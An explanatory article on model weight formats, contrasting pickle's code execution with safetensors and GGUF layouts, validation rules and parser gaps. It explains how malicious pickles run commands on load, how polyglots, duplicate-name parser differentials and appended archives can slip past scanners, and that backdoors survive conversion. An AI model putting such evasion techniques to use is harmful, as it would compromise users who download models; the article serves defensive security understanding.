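# Safetensors, GGUF and the design of non-executable weight formats

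## Why opening a model file could run code

Safetensors and GGUF are file formats for storing a machine-learning model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model computes. Hugging Face, which runs the largest public site for sharing models, released safetensors in September 2022. GGUF followed in August 2023 and is mainly for loading and running large language models quickly. Both formats are non-executable, meaning that their specifications provide for numbers and descriptions that a program reads, but no instructions for it to run.

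Before these formats existed, people mostly shared models as pickle files, and many still do. Pickle is Python's built-in storage format. A pickle file is a small program that runs when the file is read, so loading a model could give whoever wrote the file control of the computer.

### Tensors, saved models and hubs

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions. A list has one dimension, a table has two, and a stack of tables has three. A model's weights are a named collection of tensors. *Serialization semantics*, a manual page for PyTorch, the main framework for building models, includes a toy network with two layers. Its weights consist of four tensors: a two-by-four table called "l0.weight", a list of two numbers called "l0.bias", and a smaller pair for the other layer. Together they hold thirteen numbers. A large language model has the same kind of collection, with billions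 of numbers.

A model's weights are not enough to run it. According to the *Transformers documentation* for Hugging Face's widely used model library, a modeling file defines the layers and their mathematical operations, and a configuration supplies attributes such as the number of layers and the vocabulary size. The library uses these two to build an empty model, then fills in the weights.

Serialization is writing an object in memory to a file, and deserialization is rebuilding the object from that file. The software that rebuilds a model is called a loader. Training a large model is expensive, so most people download one that somebody else has trained, usually from a hub, a public site for models. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of more than 1.8 million models on Hugging Face's hub.

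Pickle became the usual format for model files because it was already part of Python and could save nearly every Python type, including classes that programmers define. JSON, a common text format for data, by default represents only a few basic types. PyTorch's standard save function uses pickle by default.

### How a pickle file executes

*"Executable documentation" for the pickle module*, in the comments of Python's source code, describes a pickle as "a program for a virtual pickle machine". The machine has a stack, which is a pile where it adds and removes objects, and a memo, which is a numbered store for objects the program will need later. It carries out each instruction once, in order, until it reaches one named STOP. The object then on top of the stack is the loaded object.

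Loading a pickle of plain data is harmless. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* shows the five instructions in the pickle of a single sentence. In order, they declare the format version, give the length of what follows, push the sentence onto the stack, copy it into the memo, and stop (STOP). Loading the file returns the sentence.

Pickle has no dedicated instruction for some objects. For these, a programmer can give the class a special method, `__reduce__`, that returns a function and arguments that are meant to recreate the object when the function is called. Kellas and colleagues illustrate this with a tensor class whose method returns a function for reading weights and the name of the file to read. When saving the object, pickle records the function's name and the arguments. When loading it, the pickle machine imports the function and calls it with those arguments. This is intended, but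 the format does not require the named function to have anything to do with rebuilding an object.

A short demonstration in the official manual page, Python's *pickle*, makes use of exactly this gap. The file contains no data worth loading. It works as follows:

1. An instruction named GLOBAL gives the name of a module and of a function inside it. The machine imports the module and pushes the function onto the stack. In the demonstration, the function is one that passes a line of text to the operating system as a command.
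2. The next instructions push a marker and then a text, here a command that prints a greeting.
3. Another instruction gathers everything above the marker into a list of arguments.
4. An instruction named REDUCE takes the function and the arguments off the stack, calls the one with the other, and pushes the result.
5. STOP ends the program and returns that result.

The greeting appears on the screen, followed by a zero, the operating system's code for success. That zero is the "object" the user has loaded. A command to delete files or send them elsewhere would have run the same way.

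Pickle's REDUCE instruction can call any function that Python can import, and those functions can use loops, arithmetic and everything else the pickle machine lacks. Comments in Python's source list "no function calls" among the machine's limits, along with no loops and no arithmetic, but "no function calls" is true only in the sense that pickle's own instructions can't define a function.

Pickle also stores functions by name only, so an attacker cannot put a function's code directly in the file. This is very weak protection, because Python has a built-in function that runs text as Python code. The attacker names that function and supplies the program as its argument. Hugging Face demonstrates this by inserting such a call, with a harmless print statement as the program, before an ordinary pickled message. When the file is loaded, the print statement runs and then the original message loads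 intact. A tampered model can run an attacker's code in the same way, then load its weights and answer normally, so the user has no reason to suspect anything.

Hugging Face identifies the import and call instructions as the threat. Importing is risky even without a call, because Python runs a module's top-level code when it first imports the module.

The pickle machine runs each instruction as it reads it, without first checking that the rest of the file is sound. Karlo Zanki of the security firm ReversingLabs made this point to the news site CyberScoop after the firm found two malicious models on the hub, which Hugging Face then removed. CyberScoop's *hugging face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* reports that a scanner on the hub checked that a pickle was valid before looking for dangerous content, and so had trouble with broken files. A pickle that breaks off halfway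 fails to load, but only after any code near its beginning has run.

Only a small part of a PyTorch model file executes. Since version 1.6, the save function has written a ZIP archive that normally stores the raw numbers in separate entries. A single entry named "data.pkl" holds the pickle, which describes how to assemble those numbers into named tensors. The danger comes from this entry, but a plain list of names, types, shapes and positions can do the same job without an interpreter. Safetensors is based on this idea, and Hugging Face's *Safetensors* describes the format as a way to store tensors safely, "as opposed to pickle", and still load them fast.

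Python's developers tried to make pickle itself safe. Up to version 2.2, Python refused to call certain functions during loading unless a programmer had marked them as safe. *PEP 307* (van Rossum and Peters, 2003), the proposal for a new version of pickle, removed these checks for two reasons: nobody had done the extensive audit needed to show that they were sound, and known bugs made them easy to get around. Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, and Tim Peters wrote that it was "better to know that you are using an insecure protocol" than to trust one that nobody had checked thoroughly. They replaced the checks with a warning against loading pickles from untrusted sources. Python's *3.14.6 Security*, part of an old edition of the manual, already advised against unpickling text of dubious origin, such as text read from a network connection. Van Rossum and Peters gave up on restricting what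 a pickle may call because it was too much work, but later developers have tried again, and PyTorch now applies one such restriction by default.

### The threat model

In their threat model, Kellas and colleagues assume that a user gets a model from an untrusted source and loads it with a trustworthy library. The attacker controls the pickle and wants to run code of their choosing on the user's machine, which is called arbitrary code execution. The code may run during loading, before the user gives the model any input, or the pickle may replace one of the loaded object's methods so that the code runs when the user first calls that method.

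The attacker can reach this position by publishing a malicious model, perhaps under a name that resembles a popular one, or by replacing a good model with a bad one. Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, treat replacement as the typical attack on the AI supply chain. Python's manual suggests a cryptographic signature for data that somebody could have tampered with. This helps against replacement but not against a malicious author, who can sign a malicious file. Hugging Face acknowledges that a signature on an upload to its hub guarantees where the file came from but not that the file is safe.

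Attackers have already used pickle files this way. Kellas and colleagues cite malicious pickles on Hugging Face that collected details of the victim's system, stole credentials, or opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets the attacker run commands on the victim's machine. The security firm Trail of Bits says the wide use of pickle makes attackers more likely to run code on the machines of those who host models, and also exposes users to indirect attacks. According to its *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), people who download models from public sources have "little to no" protection against malicious files.

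In their threat model, Kellas and colleagues deliberately exclude altered weights, altered library code, and files that merely crash the loader or exhaust its memory. That scope is reasonable for a defense of pickle but too narrow for judging safetensors and GGUF. An attacker who can no longer put instructions in the weight file still has other options, such as a malformed file that triggers a bug in the loader, a different file in the same download, or the weights themselves.

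### What a downloaded model directory holds

A model usually arrives as a directory of files, which differ in what they can do to the machine that opens them. PaddleNLP's *Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct Files* lists the files for a small language model: 942.3 megabytes of weights in a safetensors file, a 653-byte configuration, and about 11 megabytes of vocabulary and related files. Hugging Face's *Upload folder using huggingface_hub*, the record of one user's upload, shows a larger model with weights split across three files, an index that links them, and a 331-line chat template.

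| Part | Typical file | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | model.safetensors, or numbered parts | The tensors themselves |
| Metadata | Opening part of the weight file; a separate index | Names, types, shapes and positions of tensors, and descriptive entries |
| Configuration | config.json | Settings such as the number of layers |
| Tokenizer | tokenizer.json, vocab.json | Rules for cutting text into the numbered pieces a model reads |
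| Chat template | chat_template.jinja | A small program, in the template language Jinja, that turns a conversation into the exact text a model reads |
| Custom code | Python files | Definitions of layers that the installed library lacks |

A format may pack several of these parts into one file, and a directory may contain the same weights as both safetensors and pickle. The loader then determines which copy is used. Hugging Face's library loads the safetensors copy when there is one.

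The weights make up about 99 percent of the bytes in the PaddleNLP listing, but file size is a poor guide to risk, because a Python file of a few kilobytes can do anything a pickle can. Another page of Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes the "trust_remote_code" setting, which governs such files. It is off by default, and the company advises users to turn it on only for repositories they trust and whose code they have read. With the setting on, loading a model can run code from its repository even if the weights file contains no executable code.

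### Three claims about safety

People who call a weight format "safe" may mean that the format has no instructions to run, that the program reading the file has no bug an attacker can exploit, or that the model behaves well once loaded. Each can be true while the others are false.

A file that stores only numbers and a list of their positions contains no instructions, but loading it can still be unsafe. If the loader doesn't check the positions, a false one might make it write outside the memory set aside for the tensor, and an attacker can sometimes use such an error to take control of the program. PyTorch's developers write that they try to prevent memory corruption in their own restricted loader, but that it "might still be possible", and that even a successful load can produce an unexpected object that makes later code read or write out of bounds. A loader with no bugs will also still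 load a model with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that somebody trained into the weights and that a chosen input triggers. Converting such a model from pickle to safetensors removes any code in the pickle but keeps the backdoor, because the backdoor is in the numbers.

Kellas and colleagues write that safetensors encodes only weight values and "is considered a secure format after independent security audits". The first claim is about the format, and anyone can check it against the specification. The audits also examined software, and their findings about it apply to the versions the auditors read.

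A format's specification shows whether it has instructions to run. Audits, fuzzing (automatically feeding a program many malformed inputs to see whether it crashes) and disclosed vulnerabilities are evidence about the loader. They can prove that a bug exists but can only make its absence more likely, which is the difficulty van Rossum and Peters faced in 2003. Judging the model's behavior requires testing the model itself and knowing something about who trained it and on what, and inspecting the file format can't replace either. Scans of public hubs show which routes attackers actually take, and studies of adoption show how many downloads still leave the pickle route open.

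## How a safetensors file is built and what its rules exclude

A safetensors file has three parts: a number giving the length of the header, the header, and the raw bytes of the tensors. The header lists each tensor's name, type, shape and position, and this list replaces pickle's instructions. The specification is about twenty lines long and appears in Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the documentation page of the format's reference library.

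### The layout, byte by byte

Take a file with two tensors. Tensor "a" is a table of two rows and three columns, filled with 32-bit floating-point numbers, a type the format labels F32. Tensor "b" is a list of four numbers in BF16, a 16-bit type common in machine learning. The header is JSON text:

```
{"a":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]},"b":{"dtype":"BF16","shape":[4],"data_offsets":[24,32]}}
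```

The six numbers in "a" take four bytes each, 24 in all, and the four in "b" take two bytes each, 8 in all. The first offset in each pair is the byte where the tensor starts, and the second is the byte just after its end. Both are measured from the start of the tensor data, so a reader has to add the length of everything before that data to get a position in the file.

This header is 113 bytes long. The reference writer adds seven spaces to reach 120, the next multiple of eight, so the file is 8 + 120 + 32 = 160 bytes.

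| Bytes, counting from 0 | Content |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | The header length, 120 |
| 8–120 | The header text |
| 121–127 | Seven spaces |
| 128–151 | Tensor "a", row by row |
| 152–159 | Tensor "b" |

A safetensors file begins with the length of its header, stored as a 64-bit integer with the lowest byte first. If the header is 120 bytes long, the file opens with a byte of value 120 followed by seven zero bytes.

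A header may also have an entry named `__metadata__`, which maps strings to strings. In the GPT-2 file on Hugging Face's hub, it holds one pair, "format" and "pt", for PyTorch. The specification forbids numbers and nested structures in this entry. A program can still write JSON inside one of the strings, but a safetensors reader returns it as plain text.

Real headers are larger than the one above but still small. The header for SmolLM-135M, a small language model, is 30,368 bytes, according to an article on Zenn, a Japanese site for programmers.

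### What each rule prevents

The header may be at most 100 million bytes long, roughly 3,300 times the size of SmolLM's. Without a limit, an attacker could exhaust the memory of a program loading the file by making it parse an enormous JSON header.

The limit also blocks some polyglots, files that are valid in two formats at once. Many formats begin with a signature, a fixed run of bytes that identifies them. A safetensors file begins with its header length, which the file's author chooses. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023) point out in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, a Trail of Bits audit report, that an attacker can pick a length whose bytes match another format's signature. But if the fourth byte of that signature is a letter, the length is more than a billion bytes, and the reader rejects the file.

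According to the specification, the header must begin with an opening brace. Hugging Face gives no reason for this rule, but fixing the file's ninth byte gives an attacker fewer ways to disguise the start of the file as something else. The reference reader does not enforce the rule. In version 0.7.0 of *tensor.rs*, the source file for the reader and writer, the check is commented out, with a note to add it in version 0.4.0, which a package index at CERN dates to October 2023. According to the release notes for version 0.8.0, reproduced in GitHub's *Bump safetensors from 0.7.0 to 0.8.0* (2026), the reader now officially accepts whitespace before the brace, partly to allow for a different alignment of the data in future. This weakens security only slightly, since JSON allows only spaces, tabs and line breaks there. However, a reader built strictly to the specification would reject some files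 that the reference library loads.

The ban on duplicate names matters more. JSON does not specify what a program should do when a name appears twice. Dahlgren and colleagues note that Python's built-in parser keeps the last entry, while a popular parser for the Go language keeps the first. Suppose a header lists two tensors of equal size, "a" and "b", and then lists both again with their positions swapped. A program using either parser would find a complete file with no gaps, but the data that one program loads as "a" the other would load as "b", and vice versa. This kind of disagreement, called a parser differential, could let a scanner approve one model while the user runs another.

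Hugging Face warns that some parsers may not enforce the ban on duplicate names. Dahlgren and colleagues reported that the JSON library used by the reference reader rejected duplicates. In version 0.7.0, the reader's own code puts the names into a table with one slot per name and doesn't separately check for duplicates, so enforcement depends on that library.

A tensor's offsets must also match its type and shape. The reader multiplies the dimensions together, then by the size of one element, and checks that the result equals the distance between the offsets. Without this check, a file could declare a huge tensor over a few bytes of data and lead a program to read past the end. The multiplication can overflow, because 64-bit arithmetic wraps round to zero at 2⁶⁴. A list of 2⁶² + 6 F32 numbers needs 2⁶⁴ + 24 bytes, but a calculation that ignores overflow gives 24, the size of tensor "a". Since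 the 2023 audit, the reader has checked each multiplication for overflow.

Finally, the tensors must fill the data section exactly. The first starts at zero, each of the others starts where the one before it ends, and the last ends at the last byte of the file. This rule stops several things:

- Overlapping tensors would let a small file demand a great deal of memory, because many entries could point to the same bytes. One of the library's tests declares ten tensors over the same 16 bytes and confirms that the reader refuses them.
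- A file with bytes missing, perhaps after an interrupted download, fails to load.
- Extra bytes at the end could hold a second file, such as a ZIP archive or a model in another format. The reader accepted these until the 2023 audit.

A safetensors file can still be a polyglot, although Hugging Face writes that the ban on holes "prevents the creation of polyglot files". Every byte must belong to a declared tensor, but those bytes need not be weights. An attacker can declare a final tensor of plain bytes and put a ZIP archive in it. This works because ZIP allows other data before an archive. The ban still helps, because the archive must have an entry in the header, where an inspector can see its name and size. Developers also use this freedom legitimately. Version 1.5.0 of the tool onnx-safetensors can embed an entire model in ONNX, another model format, inside a safetensors file, according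 to the tool's *Releases* page on GitHub.

The rules do not cover the numbers themselves. A tensor may contain infinities or "not a number" values, and it may be empty.

### Zero-copy and lazy loading

Zero-copy loading means using tensor bytes where they already are in memory instead of copying them. It usually relies on memory mapping, in which the operating system lets a program read a file on disk as if it were memory and loads each part when the program accesses it. A safetensors file stores tensor bytes in the same layout they have in memory, so the loader only has to record each tensor's starting position, type and shape.

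This is why the example has seven spaces after its header. Processors work best with a four-byte number when its address is a multiple of four. Without the padding, tensor "a" would start at byte 121. The reference writer also sorts the tensors by type, with the strictest alignment first, so that an odd number of two-byte values cannot misalign later four-byte values. The specification permits the padding but does not require it.

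"Zero-copy" is an overstatement when loading onto a GPU. Hugging Face acknowledges, "No format is really zero-copy in ML", because the data has to travel from disk to memory. On a CPU, a loader can avoid a further copy if the operating system already has the file in its cache. A GPU has its own memory, so the data must be copied there. NVIDIA describes the standard loader as creating an empty tensor on the GPU and then moving the bytes into it.

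Lazy loading means reading only the tensors that a program needs. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* shows the first step with a short script that fetches the first eight bytes of the GPT-2 file over a network, then the header, without downloading any weights. The hub uses the same method to display information about models. In GPT-2's header, one list of 768 numbers has offsets 223,154,176 and 223,157,248, so a program that needs only this tensor can fetch 3,072 bytes out of about 548 million. The library can also read a slice of a tensor, which is useful when several GPUs each hold part of a layer.

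Lazy loading and memory mapping both need a readable header. *CryptoTensors* (2025), a proposal for encrypted model files, rejects encrypting the whole file because that would disable both.

Developers often split large models over several files. Each is a complete safetensors file with its own header, and a separate JSON index maps every tensor name to the file that contains it. The loader looks up a name in the index, opens that file and finds the tensor through the file's header. The validation rules apply to each file separately, so two files can both contain a tensor named "a" without breaking any rule. The loader then uses the one in the file listed in the index. It is up to the loading software to check that the index and the files agree.

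### Loading and saving speed

*Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (Andersen, Shah and colleagues, 2026) states that a program must read an entire pickle file before it can use any tensor, whereas safetensors allows zero-copy reads. It also states that safetensors' stricter format makes saving slower than with pickle. Someone who saves a model constantly during training and rarely reloads it may therefore lose time by using safetensors, while a model published for others is loaded more often than it is saved, so safetensors may reduce the total time.

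Loading speed also depends heavily on the loader. In *Speeding up Model Loading with fastsafetensors*, Yoshimura, Chiba and colleagues (2025) tested version 0.4.3 of the standard safetensors library on Nvidia A100 GPUs. Their four solid-state drives could together deliver 28 gigabytes per second, but loading never used more than 5. The standard loader created tensors one by one in main memory before copying them to the GPU, and it relied on the operating system to predict which part of the file to fetch next.

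Researchers at IBM wrote a loader that first moves large blocks of the file to the GPU and creates the tensors there. It can do this because the header gives the position of every tensor before the loader reads any of them. In their May 2025 paper, the loader loaded models 4.8 to 7.5 times faster from files in the same format. Version 0.8.0 of the standard library has since added the ability to read files without memory mapping and to load tensors directly into GPU memory on Apple's chips. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) lists direct loading onto other accelerators as future work.

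### What the design costs

Casey and colleagues write that safetensors greatly limits what developers can save, which might affect whether they choose it. A pickle can hold a half-finished training run with all its Python objects, but a safetensors user has to reduce these to tensors and text or keep them elsewhere. The format also restricts how tensors are stored. Many language models use one table of numbers, under two names, for both their input and output vocabulary. Safetensors bans overlaps, so two names cannot share the same bytes, and the software must drop one name when it saves the model and restore the link when it loads it.

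Another drawback of putting the header first, according to mmapped.blog's *Transposing tensor files* (2024), is that a program needs two passes to write a file, one to collect the tensors' descriptions and another to write the data. The first pass needs only names, types and shapes, so it takes little work when the model is already in memory, but it is more awkward for a program that produces tensors one at a time. In a GitHub discussion, a developer complained that saving meant loading everything into memory, but suspected the library was the cause and thought the format itself "basically okay".

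Adding a tensor later is also inefficient, because its entry makes the header longer and shifts all the data after it, so the program has to rewrite the whole file. The specification allows spaces after the header text, so a writer could reserve room there for future entries and append new tensors at the end of the file. The reference writer, however, never leaves more than seven spare bytes.

Safetensors has no signature or version number, so a program can identify a file only by trusting its name or trying to parse its header. Dahlgren and colleagues urged Hugging Face to add both before the format spread further, since a signature makes polyglots harder to build and a version number lets a format change in an orderly way. They also recommended replacing JSON with a custom binary encoding in the next version, to end the ambiguity over duplicate names, large numbers and unusual text. Hugging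 Face calls the choice of JSON "pretty arbitrary" but defends it as readable and says parsing it is quick compared with loading the tensors.

A bug report on GitHub shows the library writing `__metadata__` entries in a different order from one save to the next. Two files with the same tensors and metadata can therefore have different bytes and different hashes, a minor problem for anyone who compares files by these short fingerprints computed from their bytes.

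### Moving the metadata to the end

As a remedy, mmapped.blog proposes a format called "tensorsafe". A file would contain a signature, a version number, the tensors, the metadata and the length of the metadata, in that order. A program could note each tensor's position while writing it and finish the file in one pass. Positions could count from the start of the file because they would no longer depend on the length of a header. To add a tensor, a program would write it over the old metadata and put new metadata after it.

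Putting the metadata at the end of the file introduces downsides that the article does not identify. If a program crashes after overwriting the old metadata but before writing the new metadata, the file has no list of its tensors. An interrupted download also loses the list, whereas a truncated safetensors file still has it at the front. A program that receives the file as a stream cannot tell the tensors apart until the end arrives. Existing safetensors readers could not open the new files.

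The article discusses two further layouts. One puts each tensor's description next to its data, as the PNG image format does with its chunks. The other allows the metadata to be anywhere in the file and stores its position in a fixed header.

| Layout | Passes to write | Finding one tensor | Adding a tensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata first (safetensors) | Two | Read the header | Rewrite the file |
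| Metadata last (tensorsafe) | One | Read the end of the file | Overwrite the old metadata, then write it anew |
| Metadata beside each tensor | One | Scan the file | Append it |
| Floating metadata | One | Follow a pointer | Append it with new metadata, then change the pointer |

Floating metadata is the safest to update because the old list stays valid until the program changes the pointer, but old lists left in the file waste space. Easy updating matters little for most published models, since people write the file once and others download it many times. When safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026, Hugging Face announced that the format would stay the same.

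### What the specification can prove

A valid safetensors file contains only lengths, names, types, shapes, positions, descriptive text and tensor data. None of these is an instruction to import a module or call a function, unlike pickle's GLOBAL and REDUCE. A program that does only what the specification describes therefore never runs anything from the file, even if the file is malicious, and nobody has to scan the file to be sure of this.

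The PyTorch Foundation goes further on its page for the format and promises that loading a file "cannot run arbitrary code on your machine". That is a claim about loaders, and a specification cannot guarantee that every loader makes the necessary checks.

Some programs that read safetensors files don't enforce the format's rules. The script in Hugging Face's own documentation takes the header length from the file and requests that many bytes, with no upper limit, and it checks neither names nor offsets. The danger is small because the script only displays headers, but a loader built from it would have none of the protections. Dahlgren and colleagues found that pysafetensors, an independent reader in Python, accepted duplicate names without a warning. Developers cannot learn every rule from the specification, because it leaves the reference library's parser to determine which kinds of JSON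 are permitted.

The specification also does not control what an application does with the contents after loading. A program that ran a string from `__metadata__` as Python code would recreate pickle's arbitrary code execution problem, even with a valid safetensors file.

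## How a GGUF file is built and why it carries more than tensors

A GGUF file stores a model's configuration, vocabulary and chat template with its weights, so a program can run the model from one file. With safetensors, these are kept in other files in the model's directory. GGUF is the native format of llama.cpp, a C and C++ program for running language models, and of GGML, the tensor library it uses. Georgi Gerganov leads both projects and released GGUF in 2023, according to Wolfram's *GGUF (.gguf)*. Ollama and LM Studio, two other programs for running models locally, also use the format, as *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) notes.

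GGUF files often hold quantized weights, which a converter has rounded so that each takes fewer bits. Hugging Face's library can load these files for further training, but according to Hugging Face's *GGUF*, it first expands the weights to 32-bit numbers. The expansion does not recover the precision lost in rounding.

### The formats before GGUF

The last part of the GGUF specification describes three earlier formats. The first, called GGML like the library, had no version number. GGMF added one. GGJT also aligned the tensors, starting each at a multiple of a fixed number of bytes so that programs could memory-map them. llama.cpp's developers warned in *Make loading weights 10-100x faster*, the message accompanying the switch to memory mapping, that this was a breaking change. Justine Tunney (2023), who worked on the switch, reported that Meta's LLaMA model now loaded 100 times faster and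 used half as much memory.

All three formats stored a model's settings, such as its number of layers, as a list of values with no names or types, so a program had to know in advance what each position meant. Developers could add a setting only at the end of the list, but the vocabulary came straight after it, so an older program would read the new setting as vocabulary. The files also did not record the model's architecture, so a program could not reliably reject models it didn't support. In GGML files, developers packed the version of the quantization scheme into another number, so 2,002 meant number type 2 under version 2.

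The rounding schemes kept changing too. According to a May 2023 notice in llama.cpp's *ggml : remove bit shuffling*, old model files would stop working and users had to quantize their models again. Another breaking change followed on May 19, and TheBloke (2023) uploaded new files to Hugging Face's hub the next day in *New GGMLv3 format for breaking llama.cpp change May 19th commit 2d5db48*. The maintainers of another program built on GGML wrote on GitHub that they had seen two such changes in a week and had not finished their planned converter in time.

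The developer philpax, who maintained a Rust library built on GGML, proposed a remedy in *ggml : unified file format* on GitHub. Each setting would have a name and a typed value, and the settings could come in any order. A program could then look up the names it knew and skip the rest. To skip a value, it has to know where the value ends, so every value needs a type and every string or list needs a length.

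Several people in the discussion wanted to extend safetensors instead. Philpax objected that this would force every program to include a JSON reader, which was awkward for a C library that avoided outside dependencies. A commenter in another GitHub discussion thought this was a minor problem, because safetensors allows only a small subset of JSON and a programmer could write a small parser for it. Philpax's stronger objection was that GGML's number types were changing too fast for a format that somebody else controlled, and that a safetensors file full of them would be technically compatible but useless to most safetensors programs.

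Philpax hoped that everyone would move to safetensors within months, but that did not happen. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026), which proposes a rival format, calls GGUF the de facto standard for distributing quantized models that run on CPUs.

### The layout of version 3

The two tensors in the earlier safetensors example, "a" with six F32 numbers and "b" with four BF16 numbers, made a 160-byte file. With one metadata entry and the default 32-byte alignment, they make a 224-byte GGUF file.

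| Bytes, counting from 0 | Content |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | The signature, "GGUF" |
| 4–7 | The format version, 3 |
| 8–15 | The number of tensors, 2 |
| 16–23 | The number of metadata entries, 1 |
| 24–68 | The entry general.architecture = "llama" |
| 69–109 | The description of "a" |
| 110–142 | The description of "b" |
| 143–159 | 17 zero bytes |
| 160–183 | Tensor "a" |
| 184–191 | Eight zero bytes |
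| 192–199 | Tensor "b" |
| 200–223 | 24 zero bytes |

The opening always takes 24 bytes. Its signature lets a program recognize the file immediately, which is not possible with safetensors. Version 2 of the format widened most lengths and counts from 32 to 64 bits, and version 3 added support for computers that store the highest byte of a number first. The specification has no field for byte order. The copy of GGML's C++ reader on Searchfox, a site for browsing Firefox's source code, detects a mismatch from the version number. A version number of 3 becomes 50,331,648 when its bytes are reversed, and the reader rejects the file.

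A metadata entry consists of a name, a type code and a value. The one in the example takes 45 bytes:

8 (length of the name) + 20 (name) + 4 (type code) + 8 (length of the value) + 5 (value) = 45

Neither string has an end marker, so the reader relies on the two lengths. The format has 13 value types: eight integer types, two floating-point types, booleans, strings and arrays. An array begins with the type and number of its elements, and the specification allows nested arrays.

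A tensor's description gives its name, the number of dimensions (currently at most four), the size of each dimension, the number type and the offset. For the tensor "a", the description takes 8 + 1 + 4 + 16 + 4 + 8 = 41 bytes. Offsets count from the start of the tensor data, as in safetensors, but GGUF records only where a tensor starts. The reader calculates where it ends from the shape and type, rounds up to the alignment, and checks that the next tensor starts there.

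The zero bytes are padding, because every tensor has to start at a multiple of 32 bytes. The example is a valid container, but llama.cpp could not run it as a model because the specification requires seven more settings for the Llama architecture.

The metadata comes before the tensors, so a program has to know its size before placing them. GGML's documentation on Mintlify describes how a program can write tensors as it produces them. The program calculates the size of the metadata, leaves that much space, writes the tensors, then goes back and fills the space.

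### Compressed number types

GGML quantizes weights in blocks. In Q4_0, one of the simplest types, the ggml source code defines a block as a 16-bit scale followed by 32 four-bit values, one per weight. A block takes 18 bytes, or 4.5 bits per weight. To recover a weight, a program multiplies its four-bit value by the scale. All 32 weights share the scale, so one unusually large weight makes the rounding of the others coarser. A model with 7 billion weights takes about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 3.9 gigabytes in Q4_0.

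Hugging Face now describes Q4_0 as a legacy method. A newer type, Q4_K, groups eight blocks of 32 weights and gives each block a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit minimum. The 256 weights take 144 bytes, or 4.5 bits each, the same as in Q4_0, but the minimum lets a block fit weights that do not center on zero. Q1_0 stores 128 weights in 18 bytes, or 1.125 bits each.

These types complicate loading. A GGUF reader needs the block size for every type and must check that each row divides into whole blocks, while a safetensors reader needs only the size of one element. Developers also add types without changing the format version. Hugging Face's list includes two types, Q1_0 and NVFP4, that are missing from the specification Debian distributes. The C++ reader rejects unrecognized type codes, so even with named metadata, a user may need newer software to open a new file.

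### Metadata that steers the loader

Some metadata determines how a program loads and runs the model.

| Entry | Use |
|---|---|
| general.architecture | Selects the built-in code for the model's layers |
| llama.block_count and similar settings | Set the number and size of the layers |
| general.alignment | Determines where the tensor data starts |
| tokenizer.ggml.tokens and related lists | Convert text into the numbered pieces the model reads, and back |
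| tokenizer.chat_template | Turns a conversation into the text the model expects |

Other entries, such as the model's name, author and license, are mainly for people to read. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* recommends GGUF metadata to investigators checking whether a model file on a computer could have produced a particular output. But the format doesn't verify authorship, so whoever makes the file can name anyone as the author.

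In the 2023 discussion, a commenter from the research group EleutherAI argued that metadata is by definition nonessential, so using it to store something a model needs to run is a misuse. Philpax replied that a model's configuration rarely changes and that users like to download one file and start. On Hacker News in May 2026, GGUF's designer confirmed that the single file was intentional and that the format's structure was meant to enforce it.

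The metadata has grown since then. In 2023, one participant wanted to include only what a program needs to load the model. That excluded settings for the sampler, which picks the next word from the model's probabilities. GGUF files can now hold those settings, according to NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*, a May 2026 post by the makers of a library for running local models. The post proposes further additions, including a grammar for reading the model's requests to use tools and the separate models that process images and audio, which still come in a second GGUF file.

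The chat template, unlike the other entries, is a program written in the Jinja language, so an application needs a Jinja interpreter to run it. A malicious author can use the template to change what the model reads. According to NobodyWho, the template for Google's Gemma 4 is about 250 lines long.

The code for the model's layers, by contrast, is still in llama.cpp, and developers have to add to it for each new architecture. The specification leaves room for a computation graph, a description of the model's operations that would let a program run an architecture without code written specifically for it. GGUF's designer hoped that somebody else would add this, but by May 2026 nobody had.

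### What the parser has to handle

A user does not have to trust much more data in a single GGUF file than in a typical safetensors repository, which, as NobodyWho points out, has roughly the same contents in separate JSON files. In GGUF, however, the parser that locates the tensors also has to read all the metadata. The file has no field for the metadata's total length, so even a program that needs only the tensors must parse every entry before it finds them. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size in the first Llama models, adds 32,000 strings, each with its own length, and if the parser gets one length wrong, it misreads everything after it.

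The reference reader for safetensors checks one length against a fixed limit, then passes the header to a JSON parser and checks the result. The reader and parser are written in Rust, which prevents most memory errors unless a programmer turns its protections off. GGML is written in C and C++, which leave much more of this checking to the programmer. The GGUF specification limits metadata names to 65,535 bytes but sets no limit on the length of string values, the length of arrays or the number of entries. When the C++ reader loads a string from disk, it reserves memory for the stated length before checking whether the file contains that many bytes.

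The C++ reader is stricter than the specification in some ways. It rejects duplicate metadata keys, duplicate tensor names and nested arrays. The alignment rules also differ. The specification requires a multiple of eight and the reader requires a power of two, so a program that follows the specification would accept a file with an alignment of 24 and reject one with an alignment of 4, while the C++ reader would do the opposite.

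Typed values can also cause crashes. According to GGML's documentation, requesting a value as the wrong type aborts the program. The C++ reader requests the alignment as an integer without first checking its type, so a file that stores the alignment as text would crash the application that opens it. Other mistakes are more dangerous. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) records an integer overflow that could make the parser read or write outside its allocated memory.

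A stricter parser can remove some of these risks without changing the format. Docs.rs' *pmetal gguf* describes a GGUF reader in Rust that defines maximum lengths for strings and arrays and maximum numbers of metadata entries and tensors.

### Bytes that the reader ignores

Safetensors requires the tensors to fill the data section exactly. GGUF cannot have the same rule, because alignment creates gaps between tensors. The example contains 49 bytes of padding that should be zero, but the C++ reader never checks them. The file also specifies its own alignment, so its author has some control over the size of the gaps.

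The reader also does not check that the file ends after the last tensor. It adds up the padded sizes of the tensors, uses that many bytes and ignores the rest. Anyone can append a ZIP archive or a program to a working GGUF file, and the model will still load. A safetensors file would have to list the archive in its header. GGUF's signature doesn't prevent this because it rules out only formats that need a different signature at the very start of the file. Llama.cpp does not run the appended bytes, so an attacker who hides malware there needs another program to extract and run it.

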